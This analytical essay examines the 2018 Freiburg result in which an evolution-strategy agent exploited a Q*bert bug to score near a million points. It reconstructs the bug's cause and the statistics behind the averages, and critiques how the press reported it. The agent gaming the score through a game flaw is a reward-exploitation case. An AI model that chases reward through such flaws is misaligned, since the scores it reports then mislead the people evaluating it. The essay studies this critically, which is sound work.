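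If none of the 15 runs with other values of μ found the bug, the exploit occurred in one of 18 Canonical ES runs. The preprint's chart of these results leaves some doubt about this. Its Q*bert panel has a broken vertical axis, with marks up to 50,000 on the lower part and from 200,000 to 300,000 on the upper part, where the 263,242 run falls. The lower part extends to about three times the 16,673 points of the best ordinary run in the main comparison, which suggests that at least one run with another μ averaged well above that score.

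Such an average could have come from the same bug. One near-million game in 30 raises the mean by about 33,000 points, so a network that triggered the bug only once or twice would fall in or just above that range. Repeatedly luring the enemy off the pyramid or ordinary skilful play might also produce a score of this size. The chart shows only means, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The text describes the blinking-platform bug for only one network, so one in 18 is best treated as a minimum.

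### Why OpenAI's score was so much lower

OpenAI had reported 147.5 points on Q*bert after a billion frames. The Freiburg version of the same algorithm scored 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250 in three runs with about the same amount of training, so even its worst run scored more than eight times as much. The preprint describes the two sets of results as roughly matching, which is fair for some of the other games but not for Q*bert.

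| Game | OpenAI's published score | Freiburg version, three runs at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 994 | 3,040; 1,734; 1,522 |
| Beam Rider | 744 | 792; 708; 691 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 14.3; 11.8; 11.4 |
| Enduro | 95 | 70.6; 36.4; 25.3 |
| Pong | 21 | 21; 21; 21 |
| Q*bert | 147.5 | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 |
| Seaquest | 1,390 | 1,006; 898; 887 |
| Space Invaders | 678.5 | 1,191; 984; 845 |

In the July 2018 conference version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to episode length. OpenAI capped the length of training games and adjusted the cap as training progressed, so that processors with short games wouldn't have to wait long for the others. It mentioned, for example, a cap of twice the average length of recent games. Early in training, when most networks lose quickly, such a cap is short, and a network that could survive longer gains nothing from that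 ability. The Freiburg team allowed 25,000 steps from the beginning, which they thought steered the search towards networks that do well in long games. They added that the effect seemed to depend strongly on the game.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it with runs that use an adjustable cap. Short episodes early in training are also not harmful in general. Fuks and colleagues later trained Canonical ES on short games first and then on progressively longer ones, and its scores improved by an average of 32 percent after 10 hours.

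OpenAI used the network design from the A3C work, while the Freiburg team used the DQN design but changed its activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds to its input.

Chance variation between training runs is another possible explanation. Fuks and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported only one run of its method, so its scores could be very noisy. The Freiburg runs on Q*bert also differed from one another by a factor of more than six. If OpenAI's run and the three Freiburg runs were equivalent, OpenAI's would have a one in four chance of scoring lowest.

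Across the whole table, though, chance looks less likely to be the full explanation. If all four runs were equivalent, OpenAI's score would fall outside the range of the other three about half the time. Leaving out Pong, where every run has the maximum score, it falls outside that range in six of seven games. It is below the range in four of them and above it in Enduro and Seaquest, which fits a systematic difference whose effect varies by game.

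### Pong and Breakout

In Pong, as in Q*bert, a Canonical ES network's success depended on its starting position. A Pong game's score is the margin of victory, from −21 to 21. All three OpenAI ES runs scored a perfect 21 in every rollout, even after just 1 hour. Canonical ES achieved this in only one run after 5 hours, and the other two averaged 11.2 ± 17.8 and −9.8 ± 18.6.

The worst Canonical ES run on Pong after 1 hour averaged 0.3 ± 20.7. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so this standard deviation is close to the maximum possible. Almost no games were close, and the network won by nearly 21 points from some starts and lost by nearly 21 from others. Fuks and colleagues observed that agents trained this way could score well in Pong and still miss easy balls.

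In Breakout, the best Canonical ES runs after 5 hours had higher means than their OpenAI ES counterparts, but much larger spreads.

| Method, 5 hours | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ES (Freiburg version) | 26.1 ± 5.8 | 19.4 ± 6.6 | 14.2 ± 2.7 |
| Canonical ES | 105.7 ± 158 | 80 ± 143.4 | 12.7 ± 17.7 |

The best Breakout network had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it to clear many bricks from behind, a strategy familiar from reinforcement learning. From other starts, the same network lost quickly with only a few points. In all six Canonical ES results for Breakout, at 1 hour and 5 hours, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since Breakout scores can't be negative, this means a minority of very good games raised the average. For OpenAI ES, the standard deviation is always less than half the mean.

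The selection rule may explain part of this contrast. With 798 offspring and about 31 possible starts, roughly 26 offspring play from each start per iteration. If some starts make high scores much easier, most of the top 50 will come from those starts, and the update will mainly improve play from them. OpenAI ES also uses the results of offspring from less favourable starts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't hold in every game. In Beam Rider, the best OpenAI ES run had the larger spread, 1,173 points against 576.

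## 2018 to 2020: what the bug is and who could reproduce it

The Freiburg networks found two exploits in Q*bert. One is to lure Coily off the pyramid repeatedly, for 500 points each time. The other is the blinking-platform bug, which produced the scores near a million. Atari players already knew a version of the Coily trick, and one of them triggered the blinking platforms on a real console within weeks of the preprint. The cause of the bug is still uncertain, although a forum user proposed a detailed explanation in 2020.

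### Luring Coily off the pyramid

In the February preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a network that collects some points at the start of the game and then leaves the pyramid unfinished. It waits until Coily is next to it and jumps off the edge. Coily follows and falls too, and the cycle repeats. According to the preprint, the network loses a life with each jump, but killing Coily earns enough points for an extra one.

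Parker Brothers' version of the game awards extra lives only for completed rounds, so a network that stayed on the first pyramid would have run out of lives after four jumps, having scored 2,000 points from Coily.

In the July conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues correct the account. They write that the game fails to count the fall as a lost life, for a reason they did not know, and that the network can repeat the trick indefinitely. They also call it a known bug. If the game never deducts the life, the network loses nothing, so the trick is not an example of the life-sacrificing strategies that the team had hoped to find.

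Players had described a very similar trick. The Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT* page, a list of tricks and bugs in the home version, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that a player can jump off the right side of the top cube, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. A player can roll over the score counter this way without leaving the first pyramid. The page lists the Freiburg trick separately because the network jumped off to the left from a block near the top. According to the site's *EASTER EGGS (and more!)* page, it credits only the earliest published account it knows of, so others may have found the trick before Swingle.

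The Coily trick is far too slow to explain a score near a million. Such a score would take about 2,000 falls within the limit of 25,000 steps, or one every 0.8 seconds. In that time, a purple ball would have to roll to the bottom row and hatch, and Coily would have to climb back up to the player. At one fall every ten seconds, a full-length game would bring about 83,000 points.

### A completed pyramid that does not end

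In the blinking-platform bug, the network first plays normally and recolours every cube of the first pyramid, which should end the round. Instead, the cubes start to blink, the next pyramid never appears, and the score climbs while the network hops about in a way that looked random to Chrabaszcz and colleagues.

The points probably come from the bonus for completing the round. The game normally awards 3,100 points and moves on, but here it seems to keep awarding points without end. A score of a million equals about 320 normal bonuses. At the observed rate of roughly 40 points per step, the points would add up to one normal bonus in about five seconds.

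In the published video, the player reaches this point clumsily. Atariboy, a user of the AtariAge forum, observed that the player first loses three lives in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row, then completes the pyramid on its last life. Another user, carlsson, wondered whether being on the last life helped trigger the bug.

### Emulator or cartridge?

Many players did not believe the fault was in the game. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge on 28 February, Atariboy thought faulty emulation more likely than a bug nobody had ever seen, and recalled similar oddities on a modern console that imitates the Atari. A commenter under Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) made the same argument the next day, saying people had played this version "to death" without seeing anything like it. In a second AtariAge thread, started by mckafka99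 (2018), the user R.Cade tried to move after completing the pyramid and couldn't.

It was reasonable to suspect the emulator. The Arcade Learning Environment used an old version of Stella, probably from the 3.x series, according to Stella's maintainer, who posts as stephena. An error in how that version emulated the console could have created a bug that no cartridge ever had. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour didn't look right and that he doubted the arcade version would do the same. But the Atari cartridge is a separate program, which Arcade History credits to Dave Hampton, so Davis's comments couldn't establish whether the bug came from the cartridge or the emulator.

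Two players remembered the glitch from real hardware. Mr SQL had seen it once and didn't know what had triggered it. FujiSkunk had seen it often enough to be sure it was a bug in the game, though it never happened reliably. It happened when FujiSkunk moved the joystick while the game was still adding the end-of-round bonus, and always with Coily on the board. Q*bert usually fell off the bottom of the pyramid, and the next round appeared in strange colours. FujiSkunk had never noticed any extra points.

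Memories that surface after people have watched a video are weak evidence. FujiSkunk's details are more persuasive than simply claiming to have seen the glitch, because they include conditions that aren't obvious from the video but fit later findings. They also suggest why the bug stayed obscure for 35 years, since a player who triggered it by accident could die within moments and see only a lost life and some odd colours. The conference paper calls the bug previously unknown, which is fair if it means nobody had published it.

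Glen Sampson, posting on AtariAge as gsampson35, announced on 28 March 2018 that someone had found the bug. On 2 April, Sampson pointed readers to a video of it running on Sampson's own console. The method was to copy the network's pattern of moves, pause for a split second when the round ended, and then move. The July version of the Freiburg paper mentions that the bug had since been reproduced on the original console.

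One successful demonstration is enough to show that the bug doesn't depend on the emulator, but it reveals less about what triggers the bug. For example, Sampson copied the network's whole pattern, so the demonstration can't show whether the three lost lives matter, though FujiSkunk thought they didn't.

### The pause before the first jump

To get the endless bonus, a player must make the right moves in the right order and pause slightly before the first jump after completing the pyramid. According to the Atari Compendium, if the player repeats the exact sequence without the pause, a red Coily appears, the round ends, and the next one begins normally. This happens both with a real cartridge and in Stella.

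Sampson had found that movement on the blinking pyramid was limited to the bottom two rows. The Compendium adds that a player can climb higher by jumping when the cube underneath is blue. The player can also escape by taking the remaining flying disc at the lower left. When the disc reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear, and the round resets.

### The countdown theory

In August 2018, AtariAge users still hoped that someone would trace the bug's cause in the game's code. On 25 July 2020, ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread and offered an explanation based on how the game uses its memory.

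The console has 128 bytes of memory, each with a numbered address. According to ChildOfCv, the byte at address $D0 holds the countdown for the end-of-round bonus, and the round ends when the countdown reaches zero. The bytes just before it hold a list of horizontal positions, which the game uses to draw falling objects as they bounce down the pyramid. The list leaves out the top row because objects first land on the second. The Atari pyramid has six rows, so the list should end with row 6. If the game tried to store a position for a seventh row, it would overwrite the countdown.

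Coily gets to this non-existent row through a flaw in how he moves. A counter controls each of his hops. When it reaches 7, the game compares his position with the player's and chooses his next cube, one row down if the player is below him and one row up otherwise. When it reaches 0, he moves there all at once. A value above 14 keeps him still, and the game sets the counter to 32 when a round ends. If the round ends after the game has chosen his next cube but before he has moved, the counter passes 7 again, and the game makes another choice and adds a second step to the first.

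In the network's pattern, the round ended with the player on the bottom row and Coily just above.

| Coily's counter | Ordinary hop from row 5 | Round ends during the hop |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 7 | Game chooses row 6 | Game chooses row 6 |
| Between 7 and 0 | Coily waits | Game sets the counter to 32 |
| Reaches 7 again | Does not occur | Game adds another step, to row 7 |
| Reaches 0 | Coily lands in row 6 | Coily lands in row 7 |

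From then on, the game keeps writing Coily's horizontal position into the countdown byte, so the countdown never reaches zero and the round never ends. Coily also stays where he is, because the game has to compare his height on the screen with the player's to choose his next move, and row 7 has no height. He is off the screen, so the player appears to be alone, but his sound still plays because the game plays it when it chooses a move, not when he makes one.

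ChildOfCv called this "just a theory" and was guessing that the double move put Coily in row 7. ChildOfCv had not reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory. The post asked for a saved copy of the machine's memory from a game with the bug, but nobody appears to have published one, or a test of the theory, since.

The theory fits several independent observations. Players had seen Coily jump two cubes at once, typically after they caught a green ball, which also sets his counter to a high value. The commenter on Slashdot noted that enemies in this version "teleport" between cubes, and that a well-timed player can swap places with one unharmed. A game would behave this way if it changed an enemy's position only at the end of each hop. FujiSkunk's recollection that Coily was always on the board also fits the theory.

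It could also explain the pause, which ChildOfCv didn't discuss. If the player stays on the bottom row until the counter reaches 7 for the second time, Coily is still above the player, so the game sends him down again, into row 7. If the player has already hopped up to row 5, the player is no longer below Coily, so the game sends Coily back up. He stays on the pyramid, the countdown runs out, and the next round begins, much as the Compendium describes for an attempt without the pause. If the counter falls by one each frame, the wait from 32 to 7 would last about 0.4 seconds, which is close to Sampson's "split second". But ChildOfCv gave no speed for the counter, so the match may be a coincidence.

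The theory doesn't explain why the player can move at all during the countdown, or why climbing the pyramid depends on the colour of the cube.

### Why one network both succeeds and fails

A bug this sensitive to timing would explain why the same network triggered it in only 8 of 30 test games. This is an inference from the console findings and the countdown theory, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test it.

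If the theory is right, triggering the bug requires the player to recolour the last cube on the bottom row with Coily just above. The round must end after Coily chooses a cube but before he moves to it, which is about half of his 14-state cycle. The player then has to wait until the game has chosen a cube again. The network has no clock and can change its action only about every 0.07 seconds.

No-op starts can disturb this, because a few more idle steps may change the value of Coily's counter when the network takes control or when it finishes the pyramid. A small difference in one picture can also change an action, and with it the rest of the game. The last hop would then fall in the right part of Coily's cycle from some starts but not from others.

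Most of the Q*bert networks earned the same score from every start, which complicates the inference. Small shifts in timing may not have mattered in ordinary play, but near the blinking-platform bug they could change the score from a few thousand points to almost a million.

The inference would be fairly easy to check. The Freiburg code can replay the trained network, and its notes, as liorfuks reposted them, link to one video in which the network triggers the bug and another in which it fails to. Someone could record all 128 bytes of memory in both kinds of game. If ChildOfCv is right, the countdown byte will reach zero in the failed games, and Coily's position will keep overwriting it in the successful ones.

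## How one run changed the averages and the comparison

One Canonical ES network triggered the blinking-platform bug in 8 of its 30 test games on Q*bert, and those eight games had a large effect on the published comparison of the two algorithms. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published a mean and a standard deviation for each network, not the 30 individual scores. But those two figures and the count of eight are enough to estimate what the network scored when it triggered the bug and when it didn't.

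### The two kinds of game behind the average

Suppose all eight successful games ended with the same score, H, and all 22 failed games ended with the same lower score, L. Then:

mean = (8H + 22L) / 30

standard deviation = (H − L) · √(8 · 22) / 30

The published mean of 263,242 and standard deviation of 433,050 imply about 981,000 points for a successful game and 2,100 for a failed one, if the standard deviation was computed by dividing by 30. Some software divides by 29 instead, which would make the scores about 969,000 and 6,500. The first pair is more likely to be right, because the published standard deviation for the middle Canonical ES run, 6.2, fits division by 30. In that run, 28 games ended at 16,675 points and two at 16,650, which gives a standard deviation of 6.24 when dividing by 30 and 6.34 when dividing by 29.

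On either assumption, no game ended near 263,242 points. The failed games scored more than 250,000 points below it, and the successful ones about 700,000 above it.

The successful games probably didn't all end with the same score, but even if their scores had a standard deviation of 100,000, the average for failed games would rise only from 2,100 to about 4,000 points. The count of eight successes also fits the published figures well. With nine, the same equations would give failed games a negative average, which is impossible in Q*bert. With seven, failed games would have averaged about 24,000 points, more than any other network in the comparison, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the failed games' scores as low.

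An average of 2,100 is less than the 3,625 points for completing the first pyramid, so in many of the failed games the network can't have completed that pyramid.

The range "263,242 ± 433,050", which readers often take to contain most of the scores, runs from about −170,000 to 696,000. It includes negative scores, which cannot occur, and leaves out all eight successful games. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case across training runs. They trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, 100 times on a task in which a simulated pendulum must swing upright. About 30 percent of the runs failed and ended with scores near zero, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean didn't reach that low. Across the 59 simulated control tasks on which they trained PPO and a second method, only about 32 percent of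 the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve in a standard test.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. For the 30 Q*bert games, that range would run from the failed games to the successful ones, so readers would at least know that some scores were near a million.

### Means and medians on Q*bert

Canonical ES averaged 95,017 points across its three training runs, almost 13 times the 7,383 that the Freiburg version of OpenAI ES averaged across its three. About 92 percent of the Canonical ES points came from eight of its 90 games.

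The medians are much closer, at 16,673 and 5,075. The canonical ES median is still more than three times as high, and the size of the exploit score does not affect this comparison.

The exploit still affects the median because it determines which run is in the middle. Without the eight successful games, the network that found the bug would average about 2,100 to 6,500 points. The run that scored 16,673 would then be the best of the three instead of the middle one, and the median would fall to between about 5,100 and 6,500. The table shows the results of replacing each successful game with a typical failed one.

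| Calculation | Canonical ES, mean of runs | Canonical ES, median run | OpenAI ES, mean of runs | OpenAI ES, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 95,017 | 16,673 | 7,383 | 5,075 |
| Successes replaced, failed game worth 2,100 | 7,971 | 5,137 | 7,383 | 5,075 |
| Successes replaced, failed game worth 6,500 | 9,434 | 6,492 | 7,383 | 5,075 |

Canonical ES stays ahead in every row, but its lead in the mean shrinks to 8–28 percent. With the lower estimate for a failed game, the two medians are nearly equal.

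This replacement may be unfair to Canonical ES. After 1 hour of training, each of its three networks scored at least 5,850 points in every game. One of them later found the bug, and its ordinary play may have become worse while the search was rewarding the exploit. On a cartridge without the bug, it might have kept or improved its earlier skill. If we use that run's 1-hour score, which was 5,850, 6,625 or 8,000, the mean for Canonical ES is between 9,200 and 9,900, roughly 25 to 35 percent above OpenAI ES. Much of this lead still comes from a single run, which scored 16,673.

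### The rank test on the best runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the best run of each method with a Mann-Whitney U test. The test pairs every game of one network with every game of the other and counts how often each network wins. With 30 games per network, there are 900 pairings, and two equally good networks would win about 450 each.

OpenAI ES's best network scored 12,775 points in all 30 of its games. If the 22 failed Canonical ES games all scored less than that, each lost all 30 of its pairings, and each of the eight successful games won all 30.

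| Canonical ES games | Pairings won | Pairings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with the bug | 240 | 0 |
| 22 without the bug | 0 | 660 |
| Total | 240 | 660 |

Canonical ES therefore won 27 percent of the pairings. If the two networks were equally good and the games independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons (p ≈ 0.001). The difference is statistically significant and favours OpenAI ES.

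In the published table, however, the row appears as a significant win for Canonical ES. The team set the higher mean in bold and coloured it blue if the test found a significant difference. Usually the network with the higher mean also wins more pairings, so the mean and the test favour the same network. Here they don't, because the mean depends on the size of the wins and the test only on their number.

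This conclusion assumes that few of the failed games scored more than 12,775. For Canonical ES to win the test significantly, at least 12 of the 22 failed games would have had to score more than that, for a total of over 153,000 points. By the estimates above, all 22 together earned about 46,000, or 143,000 with the other formula for the standard deviation. A significant win for Canonical ES is therefore very hard to reconcile with the published figures. Three failed games above 12,775 would have been enough for a tie, but the blue marking rules that out.

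The OpenAI ES network would probably score higher in a single game from a random start, but the Canonical ES network would collect about 20 times as many points over many games. The published row wrongly attaches the statistical significance of the single-game comparison to the Canonical ES network, which wins only over many games.

### The tally and the Breakout rows

Chrabaszcz and colleagues count 9 significant wins for Canonical ES, 7 for OpenAI ES and 8 ties, which matches the colours in their table. The nine wins include the comparison of the best Q*bert runs. If that row went to the network that won the test, Canonical ES and OpenAI ES would have 8 wins each, with 8 ties.

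The same problem could affect two Breakout rows. The best Canonical ES run averaged 105.7 ± 158 points, against 26.1 ± 5.8 for OpenAI ES, and the table marks this as a significant win. Unlike with Q*bert, no one published a count of the good games, so several explanations fit the figures. The table shows two of them, again assuming one score for all the good games and another for all the rest.

| Good games out of 30 | Score in a good game | Score in the other games | Probable winner of the test |
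|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 459 | 35 | Canonical ES |
| 8 | 368 | 10 | OpenAI ES |

In the first case, even Canonical ES's ordinary games beat most of OpenAI ES's, while in the second, Canonical ES loses almost all pairings outside its eight good games. The paper's text suggests the second case, since it reports that the best Breakout network, from some starts, "quickly loses the game with only few points". But a few points could mean 10 or 35, and we can't tell which from the summary figures.

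The middle Breakout runs, at 80 ± 143.4 against OpenAI ES's 19.4 ± 6.6, are just as ambiguous. If four games were good, the others would average about 24 points, which is above OpenAI ES's mean, but if six were good, the others would average about 8. If one of the two rows also went to OpenAI ES, it would lead 9 to 7, and if both did, it would lead 10 to 6.

The result is clear in some other rows. OpenAI ES scored the maximum of 21 in every Pong game, so Canonical ES couldn't win any pairings. In the middle row for Q*bert, all 30 Canonical ES games scored at least 16,650 and all 30 OpenAI ES games scored 5,075, so Canonical ES won all 900 pairings.

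### What thirty test games can establish

Reassigning the Q*bert row corrects the direction of one result, but all 24 rows have a more basic problem. The 30 games in each sample all come from one training run, so a significant result shows that one trained network differs from another, not that one algorithm tends to produce better networks.

The Mann-Whitney U test also assumes that the games are independent observations, and here they can't be. The only randomness came from the no-op starts. A copy of OpenAI's game-handling code, posted as *atari wrappers*, draws the number of idle steps from 1 to 30. If the Freiburg team used the same rule, a trained network could play only 30 different games, and about 11 of its 30 games were probably exact repeats.

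The eight successes probably include repeats too. If eight of the 30 possible starts led to the bug, eight successful games would typically cover only about five of those eight starts. The OpenAI ES network's 30 identical scores provide even less evidence, but the test counts each one separately.

With so few possible games, a significance test isn't really necessary. Someone could play each of the 30 starts once and know the network's exact average and the exact share of starts that lead to the bug. Machado and colleagues name Q*bert as a game in which an agent can exploit bugs with perfectly timed actions, which no-op starts don't prevent. They credit the researcher Ziyu Wang for this information.

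To compare algorithms, a researcher needs one score from each training run. For their case study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) use each run's average over 100 test games.

By this standard, each method has three scores on Q*bert. Six different scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. The most one-sided result is for all three runs of one method to beat all three of the other, which happens in 2 of the 20 divisions. The smallest possible p-value in a two-sided test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so three runs per method cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs each, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

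On Q*bert, Canonical ES scored higher in 8 of the 9 pairings between runs, which gives a p-value of 0.20. The exception was the pairing of its worst run (5,137 points) with the best OpenAI ES run (12,775). Without the bug, and with failed games worth 2,100 points, Canonical ES would have scored higher in 5 of the 9.

### How often a run finds the bug

Three runs are also too few to estimate how often Canonical ES finds the exploit. One of the three found it, which gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for the true rate. None of the three OpenAI ES runs found it, which is compatible with any rate up to about 71 percent. The two intervals overlap across most of their range, so these runs don't show that one method finds the bug more often than the other.

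The long-run average score is just as uncertain. Suppose runs that find the bug average 263,242 points and other runs average 10,905, the mean of the two ordinary Canonical ES runs. The long-run average would then be about 13,000 points if 1 percent of runs find the bug, and about 240,000 if 91 percent do. The published runs average 95,017, but either extreme is still possible.

The team's 15 additional runs with other values of μ may narrow the range. If none of them found the bug, and if μ doesn't affect the chance of finding it, the rate is 1 in 18, with an interval from 0.1 to 27 percent. Both assumptions are doubtful, since at least one of those runs apparently had an unusually high average. Even if there were 30 runs and ten found the bug, the interval would still be about 17 to 53 percent.

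### One game in an average over several

Researchers often combine results from different Atari games into a single figure. Raw scores aren't comparable, because a perfect result is 21 in Pong while a mediocre one in Q*bert is several thousand. The usual solution is the human-normalised score, for which Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, give the formula:

normalised score = 100 · (score − random score) / (human score − random score)

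On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 100. The corresponding raw scores on Q*bert are about 164 and 13,455, so Canonical ES's 95,017 points become a normalized score of 714.

For five of the eight games, the table applies the formula to the average of each method's three runs. The reference scores come from *Agent57* (2020), except Pong's, which come from *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025).

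| Game | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES (Freiburg version) |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 73 | 50 |
| Breakout | 224 | 63 |
| Pong | 80 | 118 |
| Q*bert | 714 | 54 |
| Space Invaders | 111 | 120 |
| Mean of the five games | 240 | 81 |
| Median of the five games | 111 | 63 |

Judged by its mean score, Canonical ES appears to play at more than twice the human level and three times as well as OpenAI ES. Q*bert alone contributes almost 60 percent of Canonical ES's total. If we replace the successful Q*bert games with failed ones worth 2,100 points, Canonical ES's Q*bert score falls from 714 to 59 and its five-game mean from 240 to 109.

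The median falls as well, from 111 to 80, because Q*bert moves from the top of the list to the bottom. But the median doesn't depend on how far Q*bert is above the others. If the time limit had been twice as long, the exploit would have earned nearly two million points per successful game. The mean would have risen to about 370, while the median would have stayed at 111.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean in this way. They also criticise the median, because it would not change even if a method scored zero on nearly half of its tasks. They prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

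Aitchison and colleagues take logarithms of the normalised scores before combining games, which reduces the influence of high-scoring games. Averaging the logarithms of the five scores and converting back gives about 160 for Canonical ES and 75 for OpenAI ES. The exploit affects this average less, but still considerably, since Canonical ES would get about 97 without it. Their benchmark uses five games, including Q*bert, to estimate a method's median score on 57, so a score from the bug could raise the estimate even though dozens of those games have no such flaw.

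Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported every run separately and counted wins rather than publishing a mean of normalised scores, so the exploit distorted only one of 24 rows.

### Rough parity

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the tally to argue that a simple evolution strategy could compete with OpenAI's specialised one. That claim holds up well, since 8 wins each supports it about as well as 9 to 7.

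The 24 rows are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, because three rows come from each game and a method that suits a game will tend to do well in all three. Sorting the runs before pairing them also makes the rows depend on one another. A simple alternative is to compare every Canonical ES run with every OpenAI ES run on the same game, using each run's mean score and counting a tie as half a win. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind, the average probability that one method outperforms another.

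| Game | Pairings won by Canonical ES, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Alien | 8 |
| Q*bert | 8 |
| Breakout | 6 |
| Seaquest | 5 |
| Enduro | 4 |
| Beam Rider | 3 |
| Space Invaders | 2 |
| Pong | 1.5 |
| All eight games | 37.5 of 72 |

Canonical ES wins 52 percent of the pairings. It leads in four games and trails in four. Without the Q*bert bug, and with failed games counted as 2,100 points, it would win 48 percent. The exploit therefore makes little difference when each run counts once and only the order of the scores matters.

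An even split over eight games can hide a real difference in either direction. If we treat the games as a random sample, a result of four out of eight is compatible with Canonical ES being better in anywhere from 16 to 84 percent of similar games. The differences between games may be more informative than the total, since Canonical ES won nearly every pairing in Alien and very few in Pong and Space Invaders.

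## 2018: how the paper, the press and the proceedings told the result

One of the three Canonical ES training runs in the main Q*bert comparison found the blinking-platform bug, and the network from that run triggered it in 8 of 30 evaluation rollouts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported both facts in February 2018, but in different parts of their paper. Some journalists repeated the rollout count, but the proceedings version omitted it in July. The count of training runs rarely appeared outside the results table.

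### The preprint and the code page

In their list of contributions at the start of the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that Canonical ES can find bugs that lead to "unprecedented high scores", and in the next item that individual runs vary widely in performance. They don't give a score in either item or mention that the record score is the most extreme case of that variation.

The authors give the count of rollouts much later, where they describe how the networks play each game. They explain that the network can't always exploit the bug and that 22 of 30 rollouts ended with a low score, although the weights were the same and only the starting conditions differed. They never write that only one of three training runs found the bug. Readers have to infer this from the results table, which lists scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137.

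Chrabaszcz is more candid in the notes published with the code, *Canonical_ES_Atari*, advising users to rerun the program "until the bug appears" and reporting that it did so in 8 of 30 attempts. If every attempt begins from a random no-op start, a user needs about four attempts on average, and roughly one user in 22 will not have seen the bug after ten. The page links to a video of a failed attempt, which the preprint does not. It also labels the video of all the games "Cherry picked solutions". The preprint links to the same video but describes it only as showing evaluation runs, so its readers would have to follow the link to the code page to learn that the authors had selected those runs.

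### What the press passed on

The Verge's *A video game-playing AI beat Q\*bert* (2018) quotes the preprint's description of the bug but ends the quotation just before the sentence that reports the 22 failures. The summary in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) ends at the same point. According to The Verge, the bug allowed "near infinite points", and the result could be a "good omen" for evolutionary algorithms.

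The Verge's version spread most widely among Atari players. Slashdot reposted the opening of the article, and LS650 and mckafka99 both started their AtariAge threads with a link to it. So many players who argued over whether the bug was real had probably not seen the failure rate. Knowing the rate might have made the story easier to believe, since a bug that appears only under certain conditions is more likely to go unnoticed for 35 years than one a player can trigger at will.

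BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* also leaves out the failure rate. It adds that, as far as anyone knew, no human had ever found the network's tricks. The preprint calls the solutions novel but doesn't claim that no human had found them. Within a day of the article, FujiSkunk described both the glitch and a version of the Coily trick on AtariAge.

Other journalists did report that the bug was unreliable. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* gives eight successes in 30 test runs, and Silicon UK gives 22 low scores in 30 "trials". Neither explains that a single trained network played all 30 games, so a reader could easily conclude that the team had trained 30 networks and that eight had found the bug. That would be much stronger evidence about the algorithm, because eight successes in 30 training runs would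 put the true success rate between about 12 and 46 percent, whereas one success in three puts it between about 1 and 91 percent.

Knight avoids this confusion in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug* by mentioning that the network weights were the same each time. Leswing does too, by quoting the whole passage from the preprint in the Business Insider article *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game*. However, Leswing promises "unlimited points" in the article's own summary, and "immediately" in the headline is misleading because training took hours on 400 processors.

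CIO Dive notes that the results were "not consistent across all evaluation runs" but gives no number. It applies this to both Q*bert exploits, although the preprint reports failures only for the one with the blinking platforms. The same article says the Freiburg team beat reinforcement learning algorithms from 2017, but the 2017 work was OpenAI's evolution strategy, and the two methods performed about equally well. Alphr wrongly says the program learned to exploit the bug "every time it played".

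None of these articles mentions that two of the three training runs never showed the exploit. The omission is understandable, because a journalist would have had to notice that fact in a 24-row table.

### Warren Davis's comment

Several articles quote Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game. According to The Verge, the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the preprint on Twitter, and Tom Simonite, a reporter at Wired, joined the conversation and asked Davis whether the bug was familiar. Davis replied that he hadn't worked on this version, but that it "certainly doesn't look right" and that the arcade game probably wouldn't do the same.

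Silicon UK writes that Davis told this to the BBC. It presents his comment as confirmation that the network had found something unintended, but Davis could say only that it looked wrong. His distinction between the two versions was useful because The Verge and Alphr both place the bug in the arcade classic.

### The July proceedings

For the conference version, published in July 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues rewrote the Q*bert passage, partly to correct their account of the Coily trick. The revision also changed what readers could learn about the bug.

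| Information | February preprint | July proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented high scores" listed as a contribution | Yes | Yes |
| Mean and standard deviation for each training run | Yes | Yes |
| Scores close to a million | Yes | No |
| Low scores in 22 of 30 rollouts | Yes | No |
| Bug described as previously unknown | No | Yes |
| Bug reproduced on an original console | No | Yes |
| High variance discussed in the conclusion | No | Yes |

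The new text makes a better case that the bug is real but gives less information about how often the network triggered it. It doesn't explain why the sentence about the 22 failures was dropped. The reason may have been space, since the new text also cuts the examples of the network's input from five games to two and adds pictures of the bug.

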